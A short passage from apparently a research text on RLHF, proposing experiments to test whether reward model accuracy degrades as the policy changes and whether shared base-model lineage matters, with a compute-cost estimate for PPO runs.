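Researchers could test the other explanations in the same experiment. To test whether a reward model gets worse as the policy changes, they could measure its accuracy on new responses from several stages of training. To test whether shared lineage matters, they could train reward models from several base models on the same preference data, then use each reward model to train a policy from each base model. If lineage matters, a reward model and a policy that share a base model should do better together than their average results across all pairings would suggest.

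Such an experiment would take a lot of computing time. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.87 from one of 0.6 with 80% probability takes about 40 reward models if each correlation comes from a separate set, though fewer may be enough if the same models are used for both. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. Running PPO with 40 reward models at five values of β would take about 154,000 GPU hours, nearly three times what their whole project used, without repeating any runs to measure chance variation.
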